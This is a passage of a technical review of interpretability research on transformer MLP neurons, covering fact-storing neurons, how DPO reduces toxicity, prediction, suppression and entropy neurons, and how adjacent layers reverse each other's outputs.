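The Google DeepMind team found a neuron in layer 5 that is more active on baseball players than on other athletes, and called it the baseball neuron. If one baseball player and one other athlete are picked at random, the neuron is more active on the baseball player about 89% of the time. It raises "baseball" and lowers "football" through the attention head in layer 16. When the team fixed its activation at the average, the model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284, so the (geometric) average probability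 of the correct answer fell from about 85% to 75%. That is a large effect for one neuron, although the model kept most of its confidence in the correct answer.

The cosine between the neuron's reading and output weights is 0.456, so the neuron strengthens the direction it reads, but the larger part of its output is orthogonal to that direction. To test whether the neuron only amplifies existing knowledge, the team removed three directions from its reading weights: its output weight and two directions that promote "baseball" through the attention head. The neuron still separated baseball players from others, although its score fell from 88.7% to 83%. The team concluded that it also adds new information.

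That conclusion is plausible but not certain. Earlier layers could represent "plays baseball" along a fourth direction, in which case the neuron would be strengthening a fact already present and changing the direction that represents it. The team recognised the same problem in a related experiment, where removing everything that other athletes had in common might not have removed all the information about baseball.

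The neuron isn't specific to baseball, since on Wikipedia text it also fired on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A full test of amplification would remove the sport directions from the residual stream before a layer, rather than from one neuron's weights, and measure how much the layer still writes along those directions.

### Newer work on where models store facts

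Most of the evidence that MLPs are the main store of facts comes from GPT-style models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared several model families by intervening on attention and MLP modules. It confirmed that early MLPs play a key role in recalling facts in GPT-based models, but found that factual associations were concentrated more in attention in Qwen-based models.

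This makes it unsafe to assume that early MLPs enrich subjects in every model, but the difference may be one of degree. Geva and colleagues had already found facts in attention weights. In cases where attention extracted the answer, a single head's weights linked a subject token to the answer 30% of the time in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J. They also cite Hase and colleagues, who could change a fact by editing weights outside the places where localisation methods had found it. An intervention can show that a layer is involved in recalling a fact without showing that the fact is stored only there.

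In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) build MLPs that store facts as key-value pairs, which avoids the problem of reverse engineering. Because the researchers choose the weights, they know how the lookup works, so these MLPs could be useful for testing interpretability methods. But like the hand-built networks that compute in superposition, they only show what an MLP can do, which may differ from what training produces, and the mechanism inside the athlete lookup table is still unknown.

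### Toxic neurons before and after preference training

The work on toxicity starts from a change in behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of continuations, a preferred one $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$. It minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred continuation gains probability relative to the rejected one. Because the formula measures both against the original model, it also discourages large departures from it.

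Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to GPT-2 Medium with pairs of harmless and toxic continuations. Before training, they fitted a linear probe to the last layer's residual stream. The probe classified comments as toxic or non-toxic with 94% accuracy. They then looked for neurons whose output weights point in the probe's direction. Many of these neurons promote swear words or insults.

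Both the direction and the neurons affect how toxic the model's output is. On prompts designed to provoke toxic text, the original model had an average toxicity score of 0.453. Subtracting a multiple of the probe direction from the last layer lowered it to 0.245, and subtracting the output weight of one toxic neuron lowered it to 0.305. DPO lowered it to 0.208.

DPO left the toxic output weights almost unchanged. All the model's parameters, including these, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. The toxic neurons fired less strongly because the residual stream had shifted in a consistent direction, away from the inputs that activate them.

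Lee and colleagues traced this shift to many small changes in the output weights of earlier MLP layers. Most of these weights had moved in the opposite direction to the shift in the residual stream, because GELU gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation. For example, if an inactive neuron has an activation of −0.1 and training moves its output weights by −0.01 along the direction of the shift, the neuron's contribution along that direction increases by 0.001. A thousand such neurons together add 1.

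To confirm that the model could still produce toxic text after DPO, Lee and colleagues multiplied the reading weights of seven toxic neurons by ten, and the toxicity score rose back to 0.458. This scaling makes the neurons respond ten times as strongly when they fire. Lee and colleagues describe it as enlarging the regions of activation space in which the neurons fire, but they define those regions by whether a neuron's activation is above zero, and (leaving out bias terms, as they do) multiplying the reading weights by ten doesn't change the sign of any reading. The experiment therefore shows that the toxic output weights still work, but not that DPO reduced toxicity mainly by suppressing these neurons.

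### Small changes across many neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that second claim in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. In GPT-2 Medium and three newer models, they selected the 256 neurons whose output weights were most closely aligned with a toxicity probe. In the original model, they set each of these neurons' activations to its average value after DPO and left all other neurons unchanged. If DPO worked mainly by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, this change should have reproduced most of DPO's effect.

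It reproduced between 2.5% and 24%, with the highest figure in GPT-2 Medium, the model Lee and colleagues had studied. The table gives average toxicity scores from a different classifier than the one used in the earlier study. The last two columns show interventions on much larger sets of neurons.

| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons set to DPO values | All toxicity-reducing neurons set to DPO values | 1% edit to 55% of neurons |
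|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.203 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.216 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.125 |

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much less each neuron wrote along the toxicity direction after training. If $n$ is a neuron's average activation, $o$ its output weight and $t$ the probe direction scaled to length 1, the reduction is

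$$(n_{\text{before}}\, o_{\text{before}} - n_{\text{after}}\, o_{\text{after}}) \cdot t.$$

If a neuron has $o \cdot t = 0.1$ and its activation falls from 0.50 to 0.48, it writes 0.002 less toxicity. A neuron with $o \cdot t = -0.1$ achieves the same reduction if its activation rises from 0.50 to 0.52. Between 52% and 58% of all neurons reduced toxicity in one of these ways, and the rest increased it. The net reduction is the difference between a large total decrease and a large total increase.

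Yang and colleagues divide the toxicity-reducing neurons into four groups, according to whether a neuron's output weight points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Setting the activations in all four groups to their post-DPO values matched or exceeded the effect of DPO in two models and came close in the other two.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the four groups contain every neuron whose change reduced toxicity, more than half the neurons in the model, and exclude every neuron whose change increased it. Any set of neurons would fall into these four groups, since each of the two properties has two possible signs. In Llama, each group has about a quarter of the neurons, as expected if the two signs were unrelated. The groups are therefore a way of classifying neurons rather than four separate mechanisms. Setting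 the excluded neurons to their DPO values raised toxicity, which is more informative because it shows that the projection on the probe predicts whether toxicity will rise or fall.

The last column of the table shows a test of the idea that uses no activations from the trained model. Yang and colleagues chose 55% of the neurons by their alignment with the probe and changed each activation by 1% in the direction that lowers toxicity. This matched or beat DPO in all four models.

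A rough calculation shows how such small changes could have a large effect. Suppose 10,000 neurons each write an amount of 0.02 along the toxicity direction, with random signs. Most of these contributions cancel, leaving a total with a typical size of $0.02 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 2$. A 1% edit changes each contribution by only 0.0002, but if all the changes have the same sign, they add up to $0.0002 \times 10{,}000 = 2$. The edit can therefore remove as much as the whole layer would typically write along this direction.

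### Did toxicity change more than other directions?

These experiments give good evidence that MLP activity can mediate the change in behaviour, but they don't show that the MLP weights are its only source. DPO also changes the attention weights, and a neuron's activation after training depends on everything upstream of it, so copying that activation into the original model also copies the effects of upstream changes. One could separate these effects by giving the original model only the trained MLP weights, then only the trained attention weights, and comparing the results.

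The evidence for selectivity is weaker. Lee and colleagues show that toxic neurons fire less after DPO, but don't compare them with harmless neurons that were equally active on the same prompts before DPO. Yang and colleagues measure changes along the toxicity direction, but not along a random direction or a probe for an unrelated concept. Any small change to a model will make about half the neurons write more along a given direction and half write less. A share of 52% to 58% is only slightly above half, so a control direction is needed to show how unusual it is.

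The interventions also seem to affect text unrelated to toxicity. Yang and colleagues measured how many words the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences shared with the real text. In Llama, this score was 0.225 originally, 0.221 after DPO, 0.207 when they set the four groups to their DPO values, and 0.196 with the 1% edit. Perplexity, another measure of language quality, hardly changed. The 1% edit therefore matched DPO on toxicity in this model but disturbed ordinary text more.

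Toxicity may also involve more than one direction. In GPT-2 Medium, Yang and colleagues found three directions among the toxic output weights, each linked to different words. Many neurons pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another, so whether a neuron counts as toxic can depend on which direction is used.

Finally, the layers can reduce toxicity in the stream without dampening it in the sense of having a lower local gain. The shift Lee and colleagues describe is an offset that comes largely from neurons that are inactive on the prompts they tested. If those neurons are also inactive on most other text, the offset would be there whether or not the stream contained anything toxic. Both studies measured activations on prompts meant to provoke toxic text. Measuring the same shift on harmless prompts would show whether it depends on toxicity, and nudging the stream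 along the toxicity direction before and after DPO would show whether the gain has changed.

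## How MLP neurons promote and suppress next-token candidates

The toxicity studies chose neurons by how closely their output weights aligned with a single probe direction. The unembedding matrix has a direction for every token in the vocabulary, so researchers can use it to see which next tokens a neuron makes more or less likely without training a probe. They first concluded that MLP layers mostly promote tokens, but later work found many neurons that suppress them, especially in the last few layers.

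### Reading an output weight through the unembedding

Let $e_w$ be the unembedding vector of token $w$. A neuron with activation $n_u$ and output weight $o_u$ adds

$$n_u\,(e_w \cdot o_u)$$

to that token's logit, leaving out the final normalisation and anything later layers do with the neuron's output. The product $e_w \cdot o_u$ depends only on the weights, so multiplying the unembedding matrix by $o_u$ gives a fixed score for every token. The activation sets how much these scores count on a given text, and a negative activation reverses them.

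Softmax exponentiates the logits, so the neuron multiplies each token's probability by $\exp(n_u\, e_w \cdot o_u)$, and softmax then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, and $e_w \cdot o_u$ is 0.5 for "coffee" and 0 for every other token. The factor for "coffee" is about 2.72, which raises a probability of 0.10 to 0.23 after rescaling. If $e_w \cdot o_u$ were 0.5 for every token, no probability would change.

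These scores describe a neuron's output but don't show which inputs activate it. A neuron that promotes "coffee" might amplify a "coffee" prediction already in the residual stream, as the "well" neuron seems to do for "well", or it might redirect by writing "coffee" in response to "breakfast".

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, tested whether people could interpret the scores. They took ten random neurons from each layer of GPT-2 and of WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in each neuron's 30 highest-scoring tokens. One GPT-2 neuron's top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". In GPT-2, the students assigned 37% of the top tokens to a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. In WikiLM, the figures were 55%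 and 23%. The summed output of a whole layer was harder to interpret than its individual neurons.

The scores also predict the effect of activating neurons. Geva and colleagues picked ten neurons whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank" and fixed their activations at 3. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

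### The case for promotion

A token can become the model's top candidate because neurons raise its score or because they lower the scores of other tokens. To find out which happens, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens before and after each MLP layer on 2,000 examples. They studied updates that permanently moved the model's final prediction into first place and updates that moved the current top candidate out of first place. For each update, they recorded the scores that the ten neurons with the largest outputs gave to the token that moved.

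| Model | Event | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (24 layers) | Token takes first place | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 (24 layers) | Token loses first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM | Token takes first place | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM | Token loses first place | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

When a token lost first place, its mean score was close to zero, so other tokens had overtaken it without the neurons pushing it down overall. Geva and colleagues concluded that MLP layers work mainly by promoting tokens.

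The table supports this less strongly than it appears to. In GPT-2, the lowest scores are more negative for winning tokens than for losing ones, so some neurons strongly suppress a token even as it becomes the top candidate. In WikiLM, the mean score of a winning token is nearly zero. The table also omits the scores of competing tokens, and a token's score matters only relative to those.

Geva and colleagues also found an exception in the last two layers of GPT-2 and the last three of WikiLM, where some of the largest neuron outputs strongly suppressed the top candidate. They traced the most extreme scores to under 2% of neurons. Some of these neurons promote rare tokens in the upper layers, and some promote common tokens throughout the model. They were mostly active when the input was very short or the next token was easy to guess.

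### Prediction neurons and suppression neurons

Gurnee and colleagues showed that this exception is part of a larger pattern. In their study of GPT-2, they looked at how each neuron's token scores are distributed over the vocabulary. If the scores $s_w$ have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, two averages over all tokens summarise the shape:

$$\text{skew} = \operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{s_w - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{s_w - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4.$$

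High kurtosis in a neuron's token scores shows that the neuron singles out a small set of tokens. The skew is positive for a prediction neuron, which raises those tokens' scores, and negative for a suppression neuron, which lowers them. For example, suppose the scores for 50,000 tokens follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, except that 100 related tokens score 10 points higher. The kurtosis is then about 17 and the skew about 1.5, compared with 3 and 0 for a bell curve. If the 100 tokens score 10 points lower instead, the kurtosis is the same and the skew is −1.5.

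Gurnee and colleagues found a prediction neuron in GPT-2 Medium that raises the logits of the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years, and a suppression neuron that lowers the logits of tokens containing an opening bracket. They also found partition neurons, which split the vocabulary into two groups. For example, one raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the logits of all the others.

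Gurnee and colleagues calculated these statistics for five copies of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random starting weights. In all five, prediction neurons became increasingly common after about the middle layer, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them at the end of the network. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which could have distorted the scores, but five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters gave largely the same result. Gurnee and colleagues therefore amended the 2022 claim to say that late MLP layers build predictions by both promoting and suppressing concepts.

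The suppression neurons may not be the same neurons that caused the exception in 2022. A neuron that promotes rare tokens also lowers the probability of the most likely token, but it doesn't target a coherent set of tokens as the bracket neuron does.

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) applied the same statistic to newer models. Neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that earlier work had linked to a single concept had unusually high kurtosis, with medians at the 90th and 95th percentiles of random neurons from the same layers. In OLMo-2 7B, kurtosis rose sharply early in training, mostly in the middle and final layers, so the pattern is learned.

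Many neurons mix several concepts, however, which a single list of scores can hide. Avrahamy and colleagues turn a neuron's weight vector towards nearby directions with higher kurtosis, record the tokens that stand out, mask those tokens and search again. Each direction is a candidate for one of the neuron's functions. They had a language model describe each direction from the gate weights and write texts to match. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 71% of the descriptions led to texts that activated the neuron more than neutral texts did, compared with 49% for the better of two SAE baselines. A neuron with low kurtosis may therefore still have specific effects on tokens, and a neuron could in principle promote one set of tokens while suppressing another.

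Skew is also ambiguous in gated neurons, because flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ reverses the skew without changing what the neuron does. Ordinary random initialization makes the two versions equally likely, so classifying neurons by skew alone should give about as many "prediction" neurons as "suppression" neurons in every layer of a gated model. Telling them apart also requires knowing whether each neuron's activation is usually positive or negative. GPT-2 and Pythia don't have this problem, because a GELU activation is never far below zero.

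### When suppression neurons fire

Gurnee and colleagues observed that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress than when it doesn't. For example, neurons that suppress years tend to be active just before "1970".

The paper speculates that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain. The model has many prediction and suppression neurons for the same kind of token, and their errors might be partly independent. Together they could give a better estimate than any one of them alone.

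Suppressing the correct token can lower the average loss. Suppose the prediction neurons raise the probability of a year to 95% in contexts where a year follows 80% of the time. The average loss for predicting whether the next token is a year is then 0.64 nats. If the suppression neurons lower the logits of years by 1.56, the probability drops to 80% and the average loss falls to 0.50 nats. The loss rises in the 80% of cases where a year follows, but it falls by enough in the other 20% to bring the average down.

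This would make suppression a correction for overconfidence. The timing is consistent with this, but also with the neurons responding to anything related to years. A better test would be to switch the neurons off and check whether the model becomes overconfident about years.

Suppression neurons also differ from depletion neurons, which write against the direction they read. In the sense used here, a suppression neuron counts as dampening only if it responds to the token's own direction in the residual stream. Its firing when the token is likely makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

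### Neurons that write against the current token

Suppression also happens early in some models, with a different target. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters and looked for token detectors in the first half of each. A neuron counts as a token detector if at most five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations and it fires at least 95% of the time when one of them appears. These tokens are usually variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles".

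The largest model has 5,351 token detectors. Over 80% of token detectors suppress the tokens they detect, compared with about half expected by chance. The detector for "school", for example, promotes possible next words such as "girl" and "district", with scores of about 0.1, and suppresses variants of "school", with scores between −0.12 and −0.15.

Voita and colleagues argue that the model explicitly removes information about the current token from the residual stream. Researchers had assumed that later additions would just outweigh it. Removing it makes sense because the stream starts as the current token's embedding and has to become a prediction of the next token.

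The evidence comes from weights and activations, and Voita and colleagues don't measure how much of the current token remains in the residual stream afterwards. Their scores also use the unembedding vector for "school", so the neuron removes the current token only to the extent that this vector resembles the one that represents "school" in the early layers.

Still, these neurons come closer to demonstrated dampening than the late suppression neurons do, because they are known to fire on the token they write against. But their firing doesn't depend on whether that token is relevant to the text. A token detector fires on "school" whatever came before it, so it subtracts "school" in a text about education just as it does in any other.

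### Entropy neurons: changing confidence without favouring a token

Some neurons have large output weights but hardly affect any token's score. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium. Its weights were among the largest in the model, yet its effect on token scores varied less across tokens than that of any other neuron. This is odd, because training penalises large weights, and a neuron in the last layer can affect only the prediction.

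Gurnee and colleagues suspected that the neuron works through the final normalisation. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* and explained how. GPT-2 Small has a 768-dimensional residual stream, but its unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of those dimensions almost to zero. A vector written to those dimensions barely changes the logits directly, but it makes the residual stream vector longer, so the normalisation divides everything else by a larger number.

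For example, suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0 when the stream has length 10. Their probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. An entropy neuron now adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to the stream, in the ignored dimensions. The stream's length becomes $\sqrt{10^2 + 17.3^2} \approx 20$, so the normalised stream contains half as much of everything that was there before. The logits fall to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order of the tokens is the same, but the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are,

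$$H = -\sum_w p_w \ln p_w,$$

rises from 0.44 to 0.83 nats. This is relative dampening of every direction that affects the logits, by the same factor, so it isn't selective at all.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set a neuron's activation to its average and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated the measurement with the normalisation scale held at its original value. Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect on the loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found entropy neurons in seven models, including Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. The mechanism depends on LayerNorm, so it can't operate in the LayerNorm-free versions of GPT-2.

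An entropy neuron can also make the model more confident. If the stream already has a large component in the ignored dimensions and the neuron writes in the opposite direction, the stream gets shorter and the model's confidence rises. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 Medium whose output weight points almost opposite to that of their first entropy neuron (cosine −0.89), and activating it lowered the entropy. Activating the first neuron also lowered the entropy in some cases. One possible reason is that the stream pointed the other way on those texts.

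On ordinary text, the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small seems to work as a hedge. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but it prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one web text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting loss.

Stolfo and colleagues also gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. The model becomes very confident during the copy because attention heads called induction heads find the earlier passage and predict the same continuation. When they kept the entropy neuron from rising above its average for the first passage, the output entropy during the copy fell by up to 70%. Disabling the induction heads lowered the neuron's activation. So the neuron responds to context, but to a reason for confidence rather than to any particular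 word.

### Falling back on common words

When a model is uncertain about the next token, it can also rely on how common each token is. Stolfo and colleagues describe token frequency neurons, which change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training data. When one such neuron in Pythia-410M fires, it moves the prediction towards the overall token frequencies, which makes the model less confident.

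The neuron moves predictions towards the true word frequencies, although its output weight suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, which alone would suggest the opposite. This seems to be because the model, on average, predicts common tokens too often, so matching the true frequencies requires making them less likely.

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that the last layer of GPT-2 often lowers the probability of the correct answer to a factual question. The paper suggests that the final MLP does this by moving the residual stream towards the average output over the training data, which would protect the model from large losses on confident mistakes. It calls this hypothesis about the MLP anecdotal because it was tested only on GPT-2 models.

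### Stages of inference

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, fit prediction and suppression neurons into an account of the whole model. They propose that GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models process a token in four overlapping stages:

1. **Detokenization.** The earliest layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. **Feature engineering.** The layers up to about the midpoint build features of the text but make little progress towards a prediction.
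3. **Prediction ensembling.** Many neurons convert those features into candidates for the next token.
4. **Residual sharpening.** The last layers remove features and candidates that would add noise to the prediction.

The account began with experiments that deleted a layer or swapped two adjacent layers. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy, so the middle layers can't depend much on any single layer or on the exact order. Disrupting the first layer, however, did severe damage in every model. Swapping the last two layers also did severe damage in Pythia, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions.

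The evidence for ensembling is fairly good. Prediction neurons appear around the model's midpoint and are most common about 85% of the way through its layers. Over the same layers, the logit lens prediction begins to approach the model's final prediction. Lad and colleagues also trained probes to tell whether the next token was "ing", using the activations of 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL. Probes that combined several neurons beat every probe that used only one. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which fits the finding that these neurons fire when the tokens they suppress are likely.

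Some combined probes were more accurate than the model, but they had an easier task. They only had to answer yes or no on a balanced dataset, while the model had to choose from its whole vocabulary. The experiment shows that a group of neurons contains better information than its individual members. Ensembling requires this, but the experiment doesn't show that the model combines the neurons in this way.

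Lad and colleagues base their case for residual sharpening on the last layers, where suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons and MLP outputs are largest. Phi models have nearly 15% prediction neurons and 25% suppression neurons per layer, at least three times the density in GPT-2 and Pythia. Most late neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia therefore belong to neither class, and counting neurons doesn't measure how much of the final change comes from prediction and suppression neurons.

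### Does the last stage sharpen the prediction?

Lad and colleagues applied the logit lens after each layer and found that entropy rises in the last layers of some Pythia models, though it should fall if the last stage sharpens the prediction. They acknowledge that suppression can raise or lower entropy, depending on which token is suppressed.

In the example with logits of 4, 2 and 0, the entropy is 0.44 nats. Lowering the second token's logit by 1 sharpens the prediction and reduces the entropy to 0.27. Lowering the top token's logit by 1 instead flattens the prediction and raises the entropy to 0.71. The hedging that Gurnee and colleagues suspect would also flatten the prediction, because it lowers a likely token's logit. "Residual sharpening" is therefore a misleading name for at least part of what happens in these layers, and a neutral term such as "final adjustment" would fit the evidence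 better.

It's also unclear whether suppression neurons cause the rise in Pythia. The last layer of Pythia-410M also contains entropy neurons, which can raise entropy without suppressing any particular token. Fixing each group's activations at their averages and applying the logit lens again could separate their effects.

Other models do sharpen their predictions in the late layers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracks the gap between the two highest logits in models trained further after pretraining. The gap stays at or below 0.3 for roughly the first 85% of the layers, then grows past 4 within three layers, and the entropy falls to about zero. This sharpening doesn't always improve the prediction, since the same jump happened on 1,366 confident factual errors in Mistral-7B and 2,061 in Qwen3-14B, compared with 97 in base models. The measurements cover whole layers, so they don't show which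 neurons are responsible, but they suggest that the direction of the final adjustment can vary with the model and its training.

The last layers may delete obsolete features, but in the final MLP layer, deleting a feature is hard to distinguish from adjusting the logits of the tokens it affects. Only the normalisation and the unembedding use the residual stream after that layer, so a leftover feature can do harm only by changing the logits or the stream's length. The difference is real in slightly earlier layers, because later layers can still use the feature. The question for those layers is whether MLPs erase what earlier layers wrote.

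### Where these neurons sit in looped models

In an ordinary model, suppression neurons are concentrated in the last layers. This could be because those layers come after the most computation or because they come right before the output. Looped models help separate these explanations because they run the same block of layers several times before producing a prediction. Some also have closing layers, called a coda, that run only once.

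In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) counted prediction and suppression neurons in several looped models. In most of the models, these neurons are mainly in the coda. Ouro, a looped model without a coda, has them inside the repeated block. The neurons therefore seem to appear wherever the model has to turn its features into tokens.

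This creates a problem for Ouro, because the stream is close to a next-token prediction at the end of each pass, but the next pass needs features again. When Blayney and colleagues used the logit lens to answer multiple-choice questions from Ouro's intermediate layers, accuracy in the later passes fell at first and then recovered. They conclude that the early layers of the block move the stream out of the form used for predictions, and the later layers restore that form.

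Blayney and colleagues also found no meaningful drop in entropy from one pass to the next, so running the block again doesn't keep sharpening the prediction. Every pass uses the same weights, so the counts can't show whether a neuron is active in all passes or only in the last. The split between the two types is also uncertain in models built from Llama, whose neurons are gated, but this doesn't affect the finding about where the two types occur when counted together.

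## How layers reinforce or reverse what earlier layers wrote

Researchers test whether a layer erases earlier content by comparing the vector it adds with the vectors already in the residual stream. In early and middle layers, the added vector often points against the output of earlier layers. This seems to contradict the evidence from the weights of individual neurons, because neurons that strengthen the direction they read are most common in those layers.

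### What the cosines measure

Let $h$ be the residual stream before a layer and $c$ the vector that the layer adds, which is the sum of its attention and MLP outputs. Researchers interpret a positive cosine similarity between $c$ and $h$ as strengthening what is already in the stream, a cosine near zero as adding new content, and a negative cosine as erasing existing content. They can also compare $c$ with the vector that the previous layer added, which can give a different result.

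For example, suppose the stream is $(10, 0)$ and one layer adds $(1, 2)$, which makes it $(11, 2)$. The table gives two possible outputs of the next layer.

| Next layer adds | Cosine with the stream | Cosine with the previous layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, -1)$ | 0.57 | −0.32 |
| $(-2, 1)$ | −0.80 | 0 |

Adding $(1, -1)$ strengthens the stream as a whole but reverses part of what the previous layer wrote. Adding $(-2, 1)$ removes older content and has no overlap with the previous layer's output. Because the stream is the sum of everything written so far, comparing an update with it mostly depends on the stream's largest components.

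Neither cosine is enough to establish dampening, because a layer dampens a direction only if it writes against that direction in response to it. Two layers that always added the same pair of opposite vectors would have a cosine of −1 without either responding to the other. The cosine can also be near zero when a layer strengthens one component and erases another. Even when the cosine is clearly negative, much of the later layer's output can be new content. If two layers' outputs have equal length and a cosine of −0.2, the later output removes 20% of the earlier one, but 96% of the later output's squared length is perpendicular to the earlier output.

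### Clearing old content from the stream

The idea that later layers erase what earlier layers wrote dates back at least to Elhage and colleagues (2021). They observed that a transformer's neurons and attention heads together have far more dimensions than the residual stream, and speculated that some components clear old content from the stream to free up space.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer with a 512-dimensional stream. They measured how much of an earlier output $b$ remains in the stream $h$ with the projection ratio

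$$\frac{h \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2},$$

which is 1 if $b$ is fully present and 0 if nothing is left along it. Unlike the cosine, this ratio doesn't change when other components write at right angles to $b$.

One attention head in the first layer writes a vector that stays in the stream throughout the second layer. In the third layer, six of the eight attention heads write in the opposite direction, and the ratio drops to 0.12. To test whether these heads respond to the vector, Janiak and colleagues removed it from the input that determines what the heads write, but left it in the stream. The ratio then stayed at 0.91. The heads therefore read the vector and write its negative, which is dampening in the strict sense. However, the heads do most of the erasing, so this is evidence about attention rather than MLPs.

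Erasure can also make direct contributions to the logits misleading. When GELU-4L continues "either on the top or on the" with "bottom", the first-layer head seems to promote "bottom" over "top". Janiak and colleagues gave the head unrelated text and its apparent contribution was the same, so it wasn't using the prompt. Across a sample of ordinary text, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first-layer head's apparent contributions. Similarly, an MLP neuron whose weights promote a token could have little effect on the prediction if later layers remove what it writes.

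In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed an attention layer, later layers partly compensated, which researchers call self-repair. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the token that currently scores highest. As with suppression neurons, this reduction alone doesn't show that the MLPs respond to that token's direction in the stream.

### Adjacent layers partly reverse each other

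In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for reversal without switching off any part of the model. They ran models from seven open-weight families on about 100,000 tokens of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and calculated the average cosine similarity between the outputs of every pair of layers.

In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, with some pairs as low as −0.4. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model. Layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or positively aligned, so almost all of the reversal comes from the next layer. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the pattern. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this may be because both use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but they didn't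 test this explanation.

Random vectors in Llama 3.1 8B's 4096-dimensional residual stream would almost never have cosines this large. But real layers write mostly within a smaller set of directions, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared one layer's output on one token with the next layer's output on a different token. The average cosine was −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033. If adjacent layers simply wrote fixed, opposite vectors, their outputs would oppose each other even on different tokens, so what one layer reverses is specific to the token.

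The reversal also develops during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through training. It had appeared in the middle layers by 21%, and it kept strengthening and spreading after that. Two OLMo 2 models showed a similar progression, though these checks used a single text of about 500 tokens.

### Does reversal depend on context?

Patrawala and colleagues counted an adjacent pair of layers as a correction when its cosine was below −0.1. In Llama 3.1 8B, the word "sustainability" had 7.6 corrections on average, and a line break had 12.4. Numbers, dates and punctuation tended to have high counts. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this is because the interpretation of these tokens depends on the surrounding text. The special token that opens every text, which has no context, had no corrections. On long documents, the average count rose by about 1 for every additional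 1,000 tokens of context.

The token counts are weaker evidence than they look. Some of the highest-ranked tokens, such as "Jul" and "Today", occurred exactly 100 times in 100 documents, with the same count each time. They probably come from a fixed header at the start of every document. If so, each is effectively a single observation, and its count is high despite very little text before it. The rise over long documents doesn't have this problem, but it is small, at one extra correction per 1,000 tokens.

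### Does the next layer respond to the previous one?

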